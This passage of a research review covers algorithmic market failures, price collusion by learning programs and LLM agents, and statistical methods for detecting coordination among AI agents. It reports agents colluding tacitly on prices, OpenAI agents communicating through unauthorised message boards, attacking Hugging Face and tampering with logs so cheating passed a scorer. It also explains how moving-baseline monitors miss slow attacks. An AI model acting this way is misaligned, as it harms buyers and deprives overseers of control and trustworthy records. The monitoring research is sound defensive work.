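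That period had about 1,280 trading days, so there were more than 14 events a day on average. An alarm that responded to each one would have given little useful warning of a crash like the one in 2010. The rise around the financial crisis is also hard to interpret, because prices move more in a crisis and will cross a fixed 0.8% threshold more often for that reason alone.

Other researchers have questioned whether these events involved any interaction between algorithms. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon studied similar events in four volatile months and attributed them mainly to a type of order that a trader sends to several exchanges at once. One large order of this kind can use up the best prices on all those exchanges before anyone responds. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues, whose data identified high-frequency traders, found that these traders usually dampened an extreme price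 movement in a single share but tended to add to the pressure when several shares moved together. They found little evidence that these traders had started the movements. Johnson's group had data on prices but not on who was trading, so it could not settle whether algorithms had interacted.

### Careful firms in a fragile market

For *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed high-frequency traders, their suppliers and their regulators. He found that firms guard their code closely but rely on a small number of well-known signals. One of the most important is the price of an index future in Chicago, which tends to change a few milliseconds before the prices of related shares in New Jersey. The Treasury report found a similar link, with trades in government debt often following trades in futures on that debt by about five milliseconds. Firms can therefore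 act together while keeping their methods secret from one another, because they watch the same prices.

In a 2022 article, Bo Hee Min and Christian Borch applied Perrow's theory to automated markets, drawing on 189 interviews and fieldwork inside a trading firm. They thought trading firms could reduce their risks by adopting the habits of high-reliability organisations, but warned that practices protecting one firm may make the whole market less stable. For example, it is prudent for a firm to switch off its algorithms when prices move strangely, but if most firms do so at once, the buyers disappear. Some participants turned off their automated pricing on 15 October 2014, though the official report does not establish that this caused the swing.

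This could happen with AI agents too. Suppose a developer trains every copy of a model to stop work when it sees something suspicious. That is sensible for each agent, but a false alarm in a shared service could stop thousands of them at once.

### Stopping a crash without understanding it

The controls introduced after these failures mostly limit damage rather than identify its cause. US exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% before late afternoon, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends the day's trading. For individual shares, exchanges reject trades too far from the recent average price and pause trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the permitted range. Brokers must block orders that are obviously wrong or exceed the firm's limits. Regulators also introduced rules on audit trails and on reporting outages.

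The five-second pause in 2010 supports using such controls, because it helped stop the fall months before there was an agreed explanation. Written rules are less reassuring if firms do not carry them out. The rule on checking orders was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it. Controls can also interact. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Some of these pauses made related funds harder to value, which made traders less willing to trade.

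In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and all sell under stress. It added that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. On 7 April that year, US shares jumped within minutes on a false report that the government would pause new tariffs, then fell back when the White House denied it. It is unclear how much of the trading came from programs that read the news, but a false story that reaches thousands of similar models could easily produce this kind of movement.

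### What people could have known

| Episode | Best sign beforehand | Who could see it | Time before the worst harm | Time until the main account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds, 2007 | Burst of similar selling on 1 August | The sellers and their brokers | About 5 days | 6 weeks, but 15 months for this sign |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Shrinking supply of buy orders | Anyone with the exchange's data | About 15 minutes | Almost 5 months |
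| Knight Capital, 2012 | Error emails | Knight's staff | 89 minutes | More than 14 months |
| Treasury market, 2014 | Shrinking market depth | Trading platforms and their users | About an hour | 9 months |

The 2014 swing comes closest to being unforeseeable. Investigators had detailed records and a set of comparison days but still could not identify a trigger. However, they knew what had happened when they began, and a proper test of whether the swing was foreseeable would require a blind review. Their finding also applies only to the trigger. In both 2010 and 2014, people could see that the market had become fragile, but they had no good way to tell whether it would recover quietly, as it usually does.

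In 2007, funds knew their own positions and lenders knew those of their clients, but nobody had combined this information. This fits Star and Ruhleder's point that what a person can see depends on their relation to a system. Knight's staff, by contrast, ignored a correct warning and then misread the failure while it was happening, so more data about other firms would not have helped them.

The brief crashes that Johnson's group counted are examples of harm without a breakdown. A trader whose sell order was filled at the bottom lost money, but the exchange kept operating normally.

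### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Trading algorithms react in thousandths of a second, while AI agents usually need seconds or minutes for each step. But it is more useful to compare the speed of a failure with the speed of the people who have to stop it, and even slow agents can fail too fast for their supervisors to stop them. Knight's staff could not find the fault within 45 minutes, and OpenAI took hours to start stopping its test runs in July.

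Shared strategies are probably a greater problem with agents than with funds. The funds in 2007 used separate models built from similar data, while thousands of agents may be copies of one model. Oversight of agents from different companies is also split, much as the futures exchange and the debt platforms could each monitor only part of the Treasury market.

But coordination is much easier to look for in markets. Every order has a price, a quantity, a direction and a time, which exchanges record in a standard form, whereas one AI agent can influence another through a wiki page, a folder name or a line of code. The E-mini traded on a single platform, so Kirilenko and colleagues could study every account in that market. Market losses also have a common measure, and a price that falls too far can recover. The harm from a stolen password or a misleading file has no comparable measure, and stolen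 data can't be taken back. Experts still needed months to explain a few minutes of trading, so a failure spread over many companies' agents could take far longer to explain.

Agents are easier to investigate than trading algorithms in one way, because many of them write down their reasoning. Investigators had no such record of why a high-frequency program sold at 2:45 p.m. in 2010. The written reasoning of OpenAI's agents helped Wijk and colleagues publish a detailed account within seven weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, though it also helped that one company held most of the evidence.

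Market safeguards also require a place to apply them. The Chicago exchange could halt all trading in the E-mini at once, but agents on the open web that lose one website can move to another. After OpenAI took its agents' server offline in July, the agents soon had another message board.

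## Can coordination do harm without anything breaking?

The trading failures between 2007 and 2014 drew attention because prices moved violently and firms lost money. When software keeps a price slightly too high for years, nobody has a similar reason to investigate, because its owner earns more, as intended, and the shop or petrol station runs normally. Buyers bear the loss, but they can't see what they would have paid if the sellers had competed. This kind of tacit collusion may never cause a breakdown that would expose it.

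### How a program learns to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put simple pricing programs into simulated markets to find out whether they would learn to collude. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how much profit each action is likely to bring in each situation. In the main experiment, two sellers repeatedly chose one of 15 prices at the same moment, and the situation was the pair of prices from the round before. The table therefore had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, a program updated one of them:

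new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit + δ × best *Q* in the next situation)

Here α controls how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ controls how much weight the program gives to later profit. The programs chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. They started with no information about the market, could not exchange messages and had no instruction to cooperate.

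Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, normally until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured the result as

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

where π is the average profit per seller. πN is the profit at the competitive price, from which neither seller could gain by moving alone in a single round, and πM is the profit if one company controlled both sellers. A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means full monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of α and the rate at which random choices faded, average Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9.

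High prices alone are poor evidence of collusion. In an earlier simulation, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that sellers held back output, which keeps prices up, even when their programs had no memory and so could not punish a rival. Those programs may have held back output only because they had learned badly.

Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until prices had settled, then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded with a cut of its own, for example from a shared price of 1.78 to about 1.54, and both usually returned to the old price within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the programs gave little weight to later profit, or had no memory, most of the extra profit disappeared. These results are strong evidence that the prospect of punishment was keeping prices high.

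### Slow learning and simple markets

The obvious objection is that the programs take too long to learn. With middling settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much sooner and that firms can train their programs in a simulation first. Their own results limit the second reply. When they paired trained programs with new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. Δ then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original time.

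The simulated market was also much simpler than a real one. Δ fell to 64% with three sellers, 56% with four, and less than 60% when one seller kept entering and leaving the market. Random swings in demand reduced it only to between 70% and 80%. These effects are still large, but the experiment introduced each complication separately, and a real market may have all of them at once.

The outcome depends on design choices too. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that telling pricing programs that higher prices reduce sales could substantially change the result. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai showed that programs that ignore their rivals can also end up with high prices, because they make related mistakes while experimenting. Their behaviour would then be correlated without any of them punishing price cuts.

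### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models largely remove the objection about time, because their training already covers a good deal about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each run lasted only 300 rounds. Before setting a price, an agent received the results of up to 100 earlier rounds and its own notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention retaliation or that the competitor was also an AI agent.

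The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level in both cases, but the profitability wording led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. When asked whether a price below the competitor's would sell more, agents with either wording answered yes 20 times out of 20, so they didn't need to be told about undercutting.

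The agents' notes helped explain their prices. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned price wars, and 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues then rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The experiment also erased the agent's other notes, so the planted sentence may not account for the whole effect. But since the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions, the plans probably influenced prices and were not just written for show.

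There is less evidence that the agents actually punished one another. When a competitor's price was 10 cents lower, an agent's price in the next round was about 1 cent lower with the wording about profitability and about a fifth of a cent lower with the other wording. Prices may have stayed high more because the agents anticipated a price war in their plans than because competitors retaliated.

In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the wording that had produced near-monopoly profits. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so

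Δ = (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) ≈ 0.43

The newer model still charged too much, but the effect was much smaller than with GPT-4. The agents' memory also worked differently in the new test, so the change of model may not be the only reason for the smaller effect.

A seller trying to avoid collusion would struggle to do so through instructions. Agents that value early profit more highly should be less deterred by the threat of later punishment, but when Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer early profit, the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. Asking the model doesn't help much either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in 2024, its answer was that it would not lead a seller into collusion. But a seller might choose the more competitive wording for its own benefit, because when agents with different wordings competed,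 the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more.

Other experiments suggest looking for other patterns besides parallel prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between them. Huang, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that seller agents drifted into tacit collusion and that simple warnings often did not prevent such behaviour. Agents could also communicate in a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, and Fish and colleagues report that the agents used this to collude.

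### Traders that hold back

Similar behaviour could make financial markets less competitive without causing a crash. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders with private information about an asset's value. Large orders reveal that information and move the price, so such a trader profits by trading cautiously. If several traders have the same information, competition normally pushes them to trade more aggressively. The reinforcement-learning programs in the simulation traded cautiously instead and kept their profits above the competitive level, without communicating.

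The *Fair Observer* summarises two ways this came about. Sometimes the programs punished a rival whose trading departed from the pattern. In other cases, they shared a bias in how they learned. For example, if every program gives up on aggressive trading after a few bad results, they will all trade cautiously, even without monitoring each other.

Aaron Brown objects to calling either pattern "collusion." In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), he asks how there can be a secret agreement without any agreement. Competition law also generally requires an agreement, but economists often define collusion by the reward and punishment that keep prices high. Brown's objection is strongest against the shared bias, which meets neither definition. Investors on the other side of the trades lose the same amount whatever the pattern is called.

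Dou told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators have to protect competition and efficiency as well as stability. A circuit breaker that stops a crash would not prevent these profits, because traders can earn them while the market is calm.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which since August 2013 have had to report price changes in real time to the Federal Cartel Office, the national competition authority. Apps and websites use the reports to help drivers find cheap fuel. Germany introduced this system partly because officials worried about tacit collusion. According to trade publications, pricing software that learns from its results became widely available to stations in 2017.

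Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the price record to study what happened next. No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so they looked for structural breaks, dates on which a station's pricing began to behave differently. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, describe four markers:

- the number of price changes in a day
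- the speed of response to competitors' price changes
- the response to changes in the price of crude oil
- the response to local weather

For each marker at each station, the researchers tried every week as a possible dividing line. The standard test compares a single model of the whole period with separate models for the time before and after that week:

*F* = [(*S*₁ − *S*₂) / *k*] / [*S*₂ / (*n* − 2*k*)]

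*S*₁ is the squared error of the single model, *S*₂ is the combined squared error of the two separate models, *k* is the number of quantities each model estimates and *n* is the number of observations. A high *F* means splitting the data at that week makes the models fit much better. The researchers took the week with the highest *F* as the most likely break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its four markers had their most likely breaks within four weeks of each other.

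About 20% of stations passed this test. Some could have passed by coincidence, since every series has a week with the highest *F* even if nothing happened. The timing is better evidence, because coincidental breaks would be spread over the whole period, but most came in the summer of 2017.

Adopters may also have differed from other stations in ways that affected their profits. A capable manager, for example, might both buy new software and run the station better in other ways. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters might subsidise the software. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%. The method assumes that headquarters changed nothing else that affected margins at the same time.

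Higher margins don't necessarily mean less competition, because better software might also raise margins by predicting demand more accurately. If that were the main reason, margins should also rise at stations with no local competitor. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this in a working-paper version of the study, treating each postcode area as a market.

| Market | Change in average margin after adoption |
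|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No statistically significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | About 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre |

The published version extended the comparison to three-station markets and again found that margins rose only where every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40%. The working paper used three markers instead of four, classed about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated an average increase of only 9%. The average effect therefore depends quite heavily on how researchers identify adopters, but the result for markets where every station adopted hardly changed.

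The programs also seem to have learned to respond to price cuts. Where both stations in a market had adopted them, each became more likely to match a cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the punishment in the simulations, although Assad and colleagues could not force a station to cut its price and watch the response. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, which would fit a period of learning.

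Average prices in these two-station markets rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. Few drivers would notice this increase when fuel prices change several times a day.

The researchers did not see the software, and Clark and Ershov knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or supplier. It is also unclear whether competing stations used the same product. If they did, a supplier could have combined their data, or copies of one program could have set similar prices. The price record can't fully distinguish these explanations from tacit collusion between independent programs.

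Compulsory reporting may have made the problem worse. A program can punish a price cut only if it detects it, and the public record gave every station a fast and reliable way to detect cuts. It also provided training data. Because all German stations had to report throughout the study period, the study can't establish how much difference reporting made. But the same record also allowed outsiders to find the pattern.

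### What price screens can detect

Competition authorities use statistical tests called screens to decide which markets deserve a closer look. One common screen looks for unusually stable prices. Members of a cartel may avoid changing prices because others could mistake a change for cheating. Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues studied the collapse of a bid-rigging scheme in *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006). The average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation more than tripled. Relative to the average price, variation therefore rose by a factor of at least

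3 / 0.84 ≈ 3.6

When they applied the same idea to petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, they found no group of stations with suspiciously stable prices.

A screen for stable prices could easily miss pricing programs. In Germany, frequent price changes were one sign that firms had adopted them, and in more than a third of the sessions that Calvano and colleagues examined closely, the programs settled into a repeating cycle of prices. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) presents structural breaks as a way to detect when firms change their technology. This approach doesn't depend on stable prices, but it identifies a change in technology, which may be harmless or even good for buyers.

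Neither screen can distinguish collusion from shared costs by itself. Suppose two stations buy from the same refinery and set their margins independently. If the cost has a standard deviation of 4 cents and each margin has one of 1 cent, the correlation between their prices is

4² / (4² + 1²) = 16 / 17 ≈ 0.94

even though neither station reacts to the other. Stable costs can likewise produce stable prices, and a new supply contract can produce a structural break. An investigator can subtract the wholesale price of petrol because it is known, but many products have no public measure of cost. Even then, a high margin might reflect better forecasting, which is why the comparison with single-station markets was so important in the German study.

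Sometimes the pattern makes shared costs an unlikely explanation. In 1994, William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. After newspapers reported the finding in May of that year, dealers in several leading shares began using odd eighths almost immediately, and the gaps in those shares fell by nearly half, too quickly for a change in costs to be the cause. The dealers were people, but as with the petrol stations, the market had been working normally and researchers found the pattern in its price data.

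A screen that flags suspicious pricing gives an authority a reason to investigate, but it may not lead to a case. Clark and Ershov explain that a firm's independent decision to use pricing software would not break competition law in most countries, because enforcement has concentrated on communication between competitors. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand the programs and test them in a simulated market. This would provide much better evidence than a screen, since investigators could make one program cut its price and see how the other responds.

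### A record without a breakdown

The German case is a clear exception to the claim that people notice infrastructure when it breaks. The stations kept selling fuel, and researchers found the pattern because the law required a detailed public record. People who already suspected tacit collusion had asked for that record years before the software became common. Few of the places where AI agents interact have a comparable record.

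The record also contained an early sign, because most of the breaks in pricing behaviour came about a year before margins rose in the markets where every station had adopted. An authority running the test in late 2017 could have learned that many stations had changed how they set prices, but not yet whether drivers would pay more. Assad and colleagues were presenting their results by 2020, when the higher margins had probably lasted for about two years.

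Knowing about the pattern was not enough to make the government limit price changes. Siemroth (2026) reports that in March 2026 the German economics ministry proposed restricting how often stations could raise their prices, after the war in Iran had pushed up the price of oil, an increase drivers could see for themselves.

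## Which measurements can reveal coordination while everything still seems to work?

The German petrol study had to compare stations, because one station's prices could not show whether its higher margin depended on a neighbour. The same limitation applies to testing AI agents one at a time. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that some behaviour appears only when agents work together. Monitoring therefore has to start with measurements of many agents at once.

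### Twelve rare actions in an hour

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a probability of 0.001 of trying to open a forbidden folder in any given hour. The company should expect about one attempt an hour. If the agents act independently, the probability of twelve or more is

P(*X* ≥ 12) = Σ C(1000, *k*) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 12 to 1,000, ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 8 in 10 billion. Yet none of the twelve agents looks odd. Each has made one attempt, and an ordinary day brings about 24 of those. A monitor that checks agents one at a time must either alert staff 24 times a day or ignore single attempts, including these twelve. A monitor that counts attempts across all the agents could use a threshold of seven an hour, which independent agents would reach less than once a year.

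But copies of one model are seldom independent. By the formula used earlier for bank withdrawals, a correlation of 0.01 between any two agents raises the standard deviation from about 1 attempt an hour to 3.3. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for correlated counts, twelve or more attempts would then occur in about 2% of hours, or about once every two days.

A single faulty task can have the same effect. Suppose 20 of the agents receive a task with a missing file, and each has a 55% chance of looking for it in the forbidden folder. The expected number of attempts in that hour is

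20 × 0.55 + 980 × 0.001 ≈ 12

although no agent has influenced another. Sorting the attempts by task would expose this cause, and staff could confirm it by rerunning a few of those agents alone.

A shared cause doesn't rule out coordination. The unsolved tasks behind OpenAI's second message board gave its agents a common reason to look for help, and the agents then began to influence one another. The spike is worth investigating either way, but staff need other measurements to determine which problem they have.

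### Charts that follow a moving baseline

Factories have used control charts for about a century to notice when a process has changed. An engineer calculates the average μ and standard deviation σ of past measurements, then investigates any new one outside the range

μ ± *k*σ

With *k* = 3 and normally distributed measurements, about 0.27% of checks give a false alarm.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapts the method to agents. Its monitor regularly sends the same questions to every agent and converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It compares these lists across agents and over time, then plots the result on the chart as one number for the state of the whole group.

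The chart was tested on five simulated agents that asked one another questions from a pool of 50. The correct answers to ten of the questions kept changing, so the agents had to keep learning. When its limits were fixed from an early period, the chart repeatedly raised alarms over this ordinary learning. Limits calculated from the latest 200 readings avoided most of these alarms.

But moving limits can also shift along with an attack, so the chart misses it. The researchers programmed one agent to give a planted answer more and more often, up to 75% of the time. The chart detected the increase when it took 10 rounds, but mostly missed it when it took 800. In a larger simulation, with a simple rule in place of the language model, 100 such agents among 100,000 spread the planted answer to 57% of the others without raising the alarm rate.

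Even a sudden change soon fades from such a chart. Suppose the group's number jumps by 4 standard deviations and stays there. As new readings enter the window, they raise both its average and its spread. Once a fraction *f* of the window comes from after the jump, the next reading lies on average

4(1 − *f*) / √[1 + 16*f*(1 − *f*)]

of the window's standard deviations from its average. That is 4 at first, but only 2.9 after ten of the 200 readings are new, which is already inside the usual limits. Staff who dismiss the first few alarms may therefore not get many more.

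Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between tolerating legitimate learning and catching slow attacks, but they prove it only for charts of this kind, under simplifying assumptions. Their simulations are a limited guide to emergent coordination because the misbehaving agent followed a script. Agents that coordinate through a shared message board might still answer the test questions exactly as before. The researchers also calculated the group's number from the whole run, including later readings that a live monitor would not yet have.

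### Writes that nobody expects

The trade-off matters much less when staff know what the normal level should be. If a developer intends its agents to work in isolation, they should exchange no messages, so a chart of their messages needs no moving baseline.

The operator of a shared service can count writes to it even without knowing that agents are using it to communicate. Agents used OpenAI's package server mainly to download software, so uploads and new folders from their sandboxes should have been rare. The operator could record how many there were each hour and which agents later opened them. If one agent writes a file, several agents with unrelated tasks open it, and some of them then reply, that is good evidence of coordination through traces. The operator can find this pattern without access to the agents' reasoning.

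This method works only for services that someone watches and where writing is unusual. It would not work on a company's shared drive, for example, where agents write files all day as part of their work. A shared login, like the one OpenAI's agents had, also makes it harder to tell who wrote what. Staff also can't rely on logs that agents can change. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July attack tried to tamper with logs to make the scorer accept their cheating.

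### Warning signs from ecology

Ecologists have tried to predict sudden changes from the way a system fluctuates beforehand. A lake or forest near a tipping point often takes longer to recover from small disturbances, as Marten Scheffer and colleagues explain in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). In the simplest model, a fraction φ of each disturbance remains at the next measurement. The correlation between successive measurements is then φ, and their variance is

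σ² / (1 − φ²)

where σ² is the variance of the new disturbances. If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples.

Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake in the northern United States and published the results in 2011. Over three years they gradually added predatory fish to it and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

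The theory could also apply to agents that follow a majority. If all the agents in De Marzo and colleagues' model choose again at the same time, a small lead *m* becomes tanh(β*m*), or about β*m*, in the next round, so β corresponds to φ. As β rises towards 1, accidental majorities take longer to disappear, and a monitor could in principle measure this before the group settles on one option.

It would probably be much less useful against a message board. The statistics need a long record and a gradual approach to the tipping point, but a board can start with one agent's note. On OpenAI's second board, 53 agents posted within three hours. A new model version can also change behaviour overnight, and a new batch of tasks can increase the variance without any coordination. Staff would also have to choose the right quantity to measure. In the OpenAI training run described earlier, the overall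 rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat while the serious cases increased.

These statistics can also look better in hindsight than they are. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012) that systems that collapse purely by chance can have the same warning signs if researchers examine only the ones that collapsed.

### Accounts that behave too much alike

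Researchers who study influence campaigns on social media look for accounts that post similar text, share the same items or act at the same time. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applied such measures to a simulated social network of 50 agents, some of them instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. These agents coordinated almost as strongly when they were only told who their teammates were as when they could discuss strategy and vote on it.

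To compare what agents shared, the researchers gave widely shared posts less weight. Suppose there are 100 accounts, and two of them each share ten posts, eight of which are the same. Without weights, their similarity is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. But suppose 90 accounts shared those eight posts, while nobody else shared the other two on either list. Weighting each post by the logarithm of 100 divided by the number of accounts that shared it gives

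8(ln 100/90)² / [8(ln 100/90)² + 2(ln 100/1)²] ≈ 0.002

so the apparent similarity almost vanishes. Two accounts that share what everyone else is sharing have given little evidence of working together.

Timing provides a separate test. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of all comments in an early sample from Moltbook. At least two of them had commented on each of 877 posts. If the accounts acted independently, the gaps between their comments should follow an exponential distribution, whereas a script would make the gaps cluster around its own interval. If the average gap were an hour, the chance of a gap under ten seconds would be

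1 − e^(−10/3600) ≈ 0.0028

and 877 gaps should include only two or three that short. Dozens would suggest a common script or schedule, though not that the agents had influenced one another.

The measurement period also matters. *MoltGraph* (2026), which presents a dataset of activity on Moltbook, shows that many episodes of coordination lasted less than a day, so a weekly average could hide them. It recommends treating a match as a sign of risk rather than proof of intent, since ordinary community activity can leave a similar record.

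Detecting coordination among AI agents requires a stricter comparison than detecting it among people, because copies of one model tend to use the same phrases and a scheduler may start hundreds of them in the same second. The right comparison is with copies of the same model that did the same task alone. The study of copying on the German wikis made a similar correction by estimating the model's habits separately from its response to the content visible to it.

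### Who influenced whom

Similarity has no direction, but influence does. A common measure of it is transfer entropy, which *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as

*T*(B→A) = *I*(A's next action; B's past | A's past)

Here *I* is mutual information, or how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose A is equally likely to run either of two commands, and B's last message always determines which. If A's own history doesn't help predict the command, the transfer entropy from B to A is 1 bit. If A's history already predicts it perfectly, the transfer entropy is 0.

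*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates influence of this kind between pairs of agents through messages, shared memory, tools and program execution. The monitor puts the estimates in a table with a row and a column for each agent, then calculates the table's two largest singular values, which measure the strength of the two strongest patterns in how influence spreads. It flags a possible cascade when overall influence and the largest singular value both grow while the second largest gets closer to the largest. Venkatesh and colleagues report that it detected attacks earlier and more accurately than monitors that check messages for suspicious content.

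CASPIAN tests for influence only along connections that its map of the system marks as possible. An administrator mapping OpenAI's sandboxes would probably have drawn no connections between them, because the company had designed them to keep agents apart. Testing every pair of agents instead would produce many false alarms in a large system. A thousand agents form 999,000 ordered pairs, so a test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag about a thousand pairs by chance.

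One agent's behaviour can also predict another's without influencing it. If A starts a faulty task an hour before B, A's reaction will predict B's even though they never interact. To test whether an estimate could be due to chance, researchers often shuffle one agent's record in time and recalculate the measure. This check can fail when agents' behaviour changes over time, as the title of *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates* indicates. Shuffling destroys any trend the agents share, so two agents that merely learn at the same pace may appear to be connected.

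Better logs would solve only part of this problem. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the messages an agent has seen from those that affected it. A log can show that an agent opened a file, but the agent may have ignored what it read.

Experiments can provide stronger evidence. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) proposes giving a message to both its intended recipient and an uninvolved agent in the same role. If only the recipient reacts to the exact wording, the wording may contain a private code. The test assumes that the colluding agents don't know about it or adapt to it.

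The operator of a shared folder could run a simpler experiment by hiding new files from a random half of the agents for an hour. A faulty task would affect both halves about equally. Suppose twelve agents then try to open the forbidden folder, and at least eleven of them could see the new files. Without any influence from the files, the chance of such a split would be

(12 + 1) / 2¹² ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. The experiment would interrupt some legitimate work, and the operator would need to know which folder to test, but it deals with shared causes better than any of the passive measurements.

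### More than the sum of its agents

Some patterns exist only in the combined behaviour of several agents. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and a task succeeds only if their choices differ. Knowing one choice doesn't help predict success, but someone who knows both can predict it perfectly. Information theorists call this synergy, and they use the term redundancy when two agents carry the same information.

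Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposed a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. One of the tests calculates

*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ now; *V* next)

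where *V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess, and the sum covers all ten agents. A positive *S* means that the group's error predicts its own next value better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added together.

Riedl ran 600 groups and compared each one's score with scores from shuffled data. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the roughly 5% expected by chance, but pooling all 600 results gave very strong evidence of synergy. The test can therefore help researchers learn whether a certain kind of group tends to coordinate, but it would be close to useless as an alarm for a single group.

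It is also poorly suited to copying. Suppose ten agents repeat the same message, which gives 1 bit of information about the group's next state, and the group's present state gives the same bit. Then

*S* = 1 − 10 × 1 = −9

even though the agents are closely coordinated. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that cloned or perfectly synchronised agents can provide only redundant information. Much of the coordination on the German wikis consisted of copying, so a search for synergy could have missed it. A full separation of synergy from redundancy is also impractical for six or more agents. It has four terms for two agents but more than 7.8 million for six, so researchers usually measure pairs or small groups.

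### Reading the chain of thought

To learn why an agent did something, which none of these statistics can explain, developers can have a second model read the agents' chain of thought and flag passages that fit a written description, such as a plan to leave a message for another agent. Staff then check some flagged and unflagged passages by hand to estimate how often the monitoring model is wrong.

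The description has to cover more than conversation. When OpenAI applied such monitors to old training runs, it found that unauthorised communication often began with an agent leaving a note in an outside system as a memory aid. Another agent then found the note and realised it could use the same place to collaborate. A monitor that searched only for messages addressed to other agents would have missed those first notes. OpenAI also found increasing attempts to search for hidden files and evaluation code, and these attempts could be a reason to look more closely at the same agents.

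A monitor can recognise some signs of coordination only by combining several agents' records. During the July attack, one agent held back because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent then continued, reasoning that it now had authorisation. Someone reading only its chain of thought might have assumed that a person had approved the action. The board showed that the permission came from another agent, which had no authority to give it.

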